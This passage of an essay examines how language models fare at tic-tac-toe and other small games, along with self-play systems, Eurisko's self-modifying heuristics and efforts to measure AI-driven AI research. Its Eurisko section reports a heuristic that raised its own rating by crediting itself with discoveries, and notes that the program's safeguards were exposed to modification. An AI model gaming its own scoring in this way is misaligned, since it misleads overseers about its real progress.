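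Failure to look far enough ahead explains more of the mistakes. Topsakal and colleagues told the models to reply with a move and no commentary, so the models could not write out any analysis. Rada and Lisý varied the amount of reasoning. At the low setting, GPT-5 mini wrote about 350 tokens per move, and 76 per cent of its moves were optimal. At the high setting, it wrote about 1,900 tokens per move, and 92 per cent were optimal. Connect Four has many more continuations to check, and the models may have failed there because written reasoning covers them too slowly.

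But a model that writes more doesn't necessarily search better. In TTT-Bench, the larger models generally did better with shorter reasoning, and Mishra and colleagues found long answers that repeated the same steps without making progress.

Unfamiliar rules hurt some models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 did more than 20 points worse on the river story than on the ordinary game, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash played it at least as well. Good play also did not depend on recognising tic-tac-toe. When playing with the numbers 6 to 14, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries, but 99.1 per cent of its moves were optimal. If it had been relying only on remembered positions, it should have played much worse.

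Unusual positions may be a bigger problem than unusual rules. GPT-OSS drew 80 games against the perfect player but only 68 against a weaker program, mainly because it gave more illegal or unreadable replies in those games. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's mistakes led to positions rare in training data. MENACE had the same weakness after training against a perfect player.

### Writing a program instead of choosing a move

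A model that loses at tic-tac-toe may still be able to write a minimax program that never loses. The program examines every continuation, so the model doesn't have to analyse any position itself.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on ten games. A language model received the rules in ordinary language and the records of a few randomly played games. As in the Schema harness, the model wrote the game as code and corrected the code against the records. A program then used the code to choose moves, with Monte Carlo tree search in place of minimax. In nine of the ten games, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

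The model was only partly responsible for this success. It turned a description into exact rules, which requires understanding the game in some useful sense, but the search did the looking ahead. The program should count when testing whether the model can get a reliable result, just as an examiner might allow pencil and paper, but not when testing whether the model can think several moves ahead unaided.

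Tic-tac-toe is a poor choice for this comparison because minimax for it is a standard programming exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. Lehrach and colleagues included four new games, which makes their result much better evidence. The comparison also narrows down the cause of a defeat, because a model that writes correct code for a game and then plays it badly hasn't misunderstood the rules.

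### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A fluent speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. He compares them with babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when psychologists showed babies an object floating without support, the babies stared at it for longer, as if surprised. They understood something about gravity but had poor control of their hands.

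A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers who thought chimpanzees might lack only the vocal tract for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example for machines, in which nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched but did little better than chance at judging whether the shapes were the same. He considers the obvious alternative explanations, such as limits on the answers the networks could give, and finds that none applies.

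Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the capacity to meet the standard for a task under fair conditions, and describe three things that can hide it:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill, such as reading a board from a picture.
- The model may have too little computation, as when it has to answer without writing any reasoning.
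- One process inside the model may interfere with another that has the right answer. The chess network Leela, whose later layers sometimes replaced a checkmate with a safer move, is a good example.

Saying that a model "really" knows how to play can excuse any failure, so the claim is empty unless somebody can identify the obstacle, remove it and see the play improve. Rada and Lisý did this more than once. They first connected GPT-5 nano to an existing memory system designed for other tasks, and it drew no games, mostly because of illegal moves and replies that the software couldn't read. After they rebuilt the connection and tidied the memory, the same model drew 82 per cent of its games, so the earlier score of zero was almost no evidence of how well it could play. When they also had it review each move after a game and derive general rules, it drew 87 per cent.

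Even with a clear board, the ordinary rules and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 nano lost 22 games in 100. It had clearly learned a good deal about the game, since 88 per cent of its moves were optimal, but it was unreliable, and a single mistake can lose a game of tic-tac-toe. Millière and Rathkopf would allow that such a model may contain a sound method that fails to control its moves, but anyone who depends on the model would still have to deal with its mistakes.

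### Uneven ability

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. The solution came within two years of o1's defeats and shows that those defeats did not mean language models would never manage serious mathematics.

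This doesn't refute the inference as applied to o1, because a later system solved the problem. The conditions were also very different, since thousands of agents could try and discard ideas for days, while a model in a tournament had to name a square immediately. Testing the strict inference requires a single system that does well at mathematics and badly at the game, and DeepSeek-R1 is close to that. It scored 97.3 per cent on MATH 500 and 79.8 on AIME, but missed about one in nine questions on ordinary tic-tac-toe. Even allowing for the faulty key, a model can evidently be weak at the game and still have considerable skill at mathematics.

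One response to such a failure is that the system's intelligence is uneven. A reader of RohanS's post used the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for this, "jagged intelligence", and argued that people are uneven too, because they do well only where they have had the right experience. On this view, a defeat at tic-tac-toe is one gap among many, and no single small game could show whether a system has general intelligence.

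RohanS put more weight on the failure, with some reason, because o1 kept losing in the same way after being told about its mistakes. RohanS thought that correcting errors while working might matter more for practical usefulness than solving extremely hard mathematics problems. A single loss can come from a badly drawn board or a careless slip, but losing ten times to the same fork suggests that the system isn't learning from its mistakes, which bears directly on its intelligence under Chollet's definition.

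Faults in the tests explain many of the low scores. Pictures, bans on commentary, unreadable replies and an incomplete answer key all made models look worse than they were. But these faults don't explain why a model misses an immediate win when it has the board in front of it and as much time as it needs.

Failure under fair conditions still supports a narrower conclusion, that doing well at mathematics does not guarantee that a system can reliably look a few moves ahead. Users could safely assume this ability in a person who is good at mathematics, and they are likely to assume it in these systems without noticing. Success at tic-tac-toe is no safer a guide, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten defeats at Connect Four show.

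## Whether improvement at a game carries over to anything else

MENACE started out losing at tic-tac-toe and learned to draw, although nobody told it the right moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and went on to beat a champion chess program. Both improved through their own play, but only at the game they were playing. Each used the same learning procedure throughout, so neither was self-improving AI in the sense of getting better at learning.

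### Better play, a better learner and a better improver

Brooks's reconstruction of MENACE usually needed about 200 games to learn to draw every time against a perfect player. Over those games, the machine became a better player. In a hypothetical example, someone changes the rules for adding and removing beads, and a new machine reaches the same standard in 120 games, which makes it a better learner. If that person took a month to find the new rules, then used the experience to find a still better set in a week, the person has also become better at improving learners.

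All of these machines end up drawing every game, so you have to compare the learners by how many games they needed to reach that point. To judge whether the improver got better, you have to compare how quickly the learners got better at learning. A seed AI, as Yudkowsky described it in 2001, would have to become a better improver, because each change has to help with the next. MENACE did not improve its own way of learning, since Michie chose the rules for adding and removing beads.

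### How AlphaZero teaches itself

AlphaZero learns by self-play, which means that it plays both sides of every game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a number, v, that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

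1. Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. It concentrates on moves that the network favours, that lead to promising positions or that it has rarely tried.
2. It chooses moves for both sides according to how often the search visited them.
3. When the game ends, it records the result, z, as −1, 0 or 1.
4. It adjusts the network to bring v closer to z, and the move probabilities closer to those from the search.

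Looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The fourth step therefore trains the network to guess what a search would have found, and the next search starts from better guesses. Training reduces this quantity:

```
l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²
```

Here p is the network's move probabilities, π is the search's move probabilities, and θ is the network's parameters. If the network rates a position at 0.6 and the player goes on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the game is drawn, it is 0.36. The second term shrinks as p approaches π, and the third discourages very large parameters.

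AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after training for four hours on games generated by 5,000 specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. It had received no human games or advice about strategy.

The rules, the scoring, the search and the formula above stayed the same throughout the 700,000 training steps. People made the changes to the learner. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that learned only Go, generated games with its best version so far, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55 per cent of the games between them. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped that contest and updated a single network continuously. AlphaGo Zero also tuned its search settings automatically. This is a modest case of a machine improving a learner, but people had chosen the tuning method, and the method did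 not improve itself.

Nothing AlphaZero learned in one game carried over to another, because each game had its own network. Mastering chess could not have shortened the time it needed for shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with a form of general learning, limited to three games, but notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Why the lessons run out in tic-tac-toe

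Self-play provides an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner, but it works only while some moves lead to better results than others. Once both sides play tic-tac-toe perfectly, every game is a draw, so the outcome z is always 0. The network correctly predicts 0, and the search gives no basis for choosing among safe moves. If the program tries a bad move and loses, the loss only confirms what it has already learned.

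The training rule in another self-play system shows this in numbers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models to play small games against themselves. For each game and each side, their program keeps a running average, b, of past results. After a result R, it updates the average and works out how much credit, A, to give the moves:

```
b ← 0.95b + 0.05R
A = R − b
```

Suppose X has been winning slightly more than it loses, and its average is 0.2. A draw lowers the average to 0.19 and gives X's moves a credit of −0.19, which makes those moves less likely. After 100 draws in a row, the average is about 0.001 and the credit is almost zero. From then on, the games hardly change the model.

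A program that breaks even in self-play may still be learning. Liu and colleagues' model won between 50 and 53 per cent of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself at each stage they measured, while its results on outside tests were rising. Learning can continue for a long time in Go because the game is so large that a better player can keep finding ways to win. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is easy to reach, and a program that has reached it needs a new game to keep learning, but self-play does not supply one.

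### A program that altered its own rules of thumb

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, was an early attempt to build a program that was better at improving. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. AM started from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. But after about 200 discoveries, its share of good ideas fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to numbers, so the program needed to find new ones.

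Lenat's *EURISKO* describes how the program of that name stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could work on other heuristics. A rule called H12 had often succeeded, and another rule was to generalise anything that often succeeded. Eurisko therefore replaced "and" with "or" in H12's test of whether it might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was never useful more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests, became permanent, which made Eurisko very slightly better at improving its own heuristics.

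Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships, and each ship involved about 50 choices, such as armour, engines and weapons. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet. Eurisko then varied the design, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It learned, for example, that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and it cut its rating of those guns from 500 to 100.

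Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won easily, and several opponents resigned almost at once. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Johnson, announced the final version only a week or so beforehand. Eurisko won again with a very different fleet. Lenat withdrew after the organisers said they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

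Eurisko's second win is stronger evidence than its first that it had become a better learner. Lenat told Johnson that a week of preparation would not have been enough in 1981, but some of Eurisko's general rules still applied in 1982, such as choosing designs that were nearly extreme. However, the two versions of the game were similar, and Lenat had also gained a year's experience.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone. His involvement matters more for self-improvement than for winning a tournament, because a large part of self-improvement is deciding which changes to keep.

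Many of the discoveries also depended on quirks of the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real ships.

Tic-tac-toe had a minor part in the Eurisko project. Lenat added it, along with Go, to check that the program's general concepts about games really were general. Strategies such as feints and traps had little use in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to search completely. Eurisko did use them in Go, although it never played Go very well.

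### Why Eurisko did not keep improving

Finding heuristics proved far harder than finding mathematical concepts, though Lenat had expected the two to be much alike. AM had represented each concept as a short program in Lisp, whose structure is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. The same kinds of change to a heuristic almost always produced something useless or worse, so Lenat designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of small, labelled parts. Lenat's new language probably did more for Eurisko's ability to improve than any rule Eurisko discovered.

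Eurisko always introduced bugs when it tried to rewrite the code that controlled it. In other parts of its program, it sometimes replaced a slow test of equality with a faster but narrower one. A few of these changes helped, but most broke something. In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory.

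Eurisko also did not measure its own progress reliably. One new heuristic quickly reached a rating of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Ordinary safeguards would not have worked, since the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat therefore added a separate "meta-level" to the program.

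In Traveller, Eurisko could test a new design in a simulated battle that took half an hour or less. It had no comparable test for a heuristic for finding other heuristics, whose value might become clear only after long use in several subjects. This is probably why it did so much better at improving fleets than at improving itself.

Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Some later readers doubted that Eurisko had done as much as Lenat reported. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code for both programs, possibly with the Traveller material, has since turned up in public archives, which should make Lenat's account easier to check.

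### Training a language model on three small games

AlphaZero had no way to apply what it learned from chess to anything else, but a language model uses the same network for games, mathematics and conversation. Training on a game can therefore change how it does other things. Liu and colleagues tested this by having models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the training rewarded them only for the result of the game. The researchers then gave the models eight tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects.

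The table gives average scores. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of each model to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
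| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

None of the models saw a mathematics problem during this training, so some of the improvement did carry over. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from ViGaL, an experiment by Xie and colleagues with visual and spatial games. Training on games can therefore improve mathematical performance, at least for some models.

It is unclear how much tic-tac-toe contributed to this. Training the smallest model on Kuhn poker alone raised its average to 43.4 per cent, and adding both tic-tac-toe and negotiation raised it by only another 1.1 points. The main results do not include a model trained on tic-tac-toe alone. When Nagar and Tan trained small models on that game, even their skill at tic-tac-toe depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board.

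Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. Training against a player who moved at random made the model worse. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the model's win rate from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its scores on the other tests rose less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's habits, while self-play required it to keep reasoning.

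GPT-4.1 classified 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions in a search for habits that carried over from one to the other. One was working through cases, as when a poker player considers folding and then calling, or a mathematician tries n = 0 and then n = 1. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These figures are consistent with the model having learned useful habits from the games, but they do not show that those habits caused the higher scores.

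### New ability or better use of old ability

The three base models, which had learned to predict text but had little training in following instructions or solving problems, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two models, which had already had such training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Poker cannot teach a model algebra, so the games probably helped the base models use mathematics they already knew, for instance by writing out the steps and finishing with a clear answer.

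The results on unfamiliar games support the same conclusion. Before training, the smallest base model won 0.2 per cent of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6 per cent. Tic-tac-toe has no dice, so the base model had probably been failing at something basic, such as giving a valid reply. An ordinary instruction-trained model with no self-play training also won 97.6 per cent. Across six games, that model averaged 57.6 per cent, compared with 52.9 for the model trained only on tic-tac-toe and 59.5 for the model trained on all three games.

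This does not explain everything. The DeepSeek model had already been trained extensively in reasoning, yet self-play still raised its average by 1.4 points, while imitation lowered it. But a gain that small is not strong evidence by itself.

Even a large gain in mathematics would not mean the model had become a better learner. Liu and colleagues chose the training method and the size of each adjustment, and kept both fixed. Progress also began to level off with longer training. A more informative experiment, which they mention, would have been to give the trained model a few examples from a new subject and see how much it improved. If it needed fewer examples than a copy not trained on the games, the games would have made it a better learner.

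### Measuring AI research directly

Some companies now measure how well AI systems can improve AI. Like chess, this is a task, but success at it produces a better learner, which may in turn be better at improving AI. By contrast, finding a winning line in tic-tac-toe does not change how the program learns.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The November update reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

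Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Some of the rise may also have come from researchers handing over different tasks, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes, a problem that game scores avoid because the game stays the same.

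People still supplied most of the main ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had identified key insights. That is a larger role than carrying out instructions, but Codex still shared it with people, as Eurisko did with Lenat.

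Agents that complete more research tasks do not necessarily make models improve faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents do 60 per cent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of the original time, so it is only about two and a half times faster. Limited computing power can also hold up progress, since the experiments still have to run.

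It is therefore important to measure the models the research produces. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian news report, cites an OpenAI figure that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, was 14 points a year. The difference is consistent with a modest acceleration, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

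Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If METR is right, AI was already helping to speed up AI progress, which no game score could have shown.

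Research tasks can share a weakness with games if testers choose only those with a clear result. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test designed to avoid this. Its researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents proposed some impressive directions, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents failed at choosing what to pursue and recognising when to change course, and a game with fixed rules and a clear winner hardly tests those skills.

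### A test with a series of unfamiliar games

Games could still test whether a system is becoming a better learner. Testers would give it a long series of unfamiliar games and count how many plays it needed to master each one, where mastery might mean playing a strong opponent ten times in a row without losing. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns each game, but its average score does not show whether the system learned the fortieth game faster than the first.

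The table shows how three systems might do. All the figures are invented.

| Games in the series | Starts afresh each time | Keeps notes from earlier games | Can change how it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 plays | 200 plays | 200 plays |
| 11–20 | 204 plays | 140 plays | 160 plays |
| 21–30 | 197 plays | 119 plays | 112 plays |
| 31–40 | 201 plays | 113 plays | 62 plays |

The system that starts afresh shows no trend. AlphaZero would probably show none either, however well it played each game. The system with notes needs 30 per cent fewer plays in the second group of games than in the first, but the reduction from each group to the next then falls to 15 per cent and 5 per cent. It benefits from knowing what games tend to be like, but soon has little more of this kind to learn. For the system that can change how it learns, the reductions grow from 20 per cent to 30 and then 45. It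 is becoming a better learner at an increasing rate, as a better improver would.

Testers would have to rule out simpler explanations for any improvement. The later games might be easier, so a fresh copy of the original system should play them too. If it also needed only 62 plays, the apparent improvement would be due to easier games. Testers should record all human help, given how much Lenat contributed to Eurisko. They should also measure computation, because a system could need fewer plays by doing more computation before each move.

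The fall might also depend on similarities between the games. A system that has played 30 games on grids may have learned mostly about grids, so the series should end with something different, such as card games. Even a trend over 40 games would not show that improvement could continue indefinitely, since AM also did well at first and then stalled.

The largest uncertainty would be whether the gain extended beyond games. A system that can master a new game in 62 plays may be no quicker at working out why a training run failed, when each attempt takes a day and several explanations fit the result. Testers could check this by giving the same research problems to the system that had played all 40 games and to a copy that had played none.
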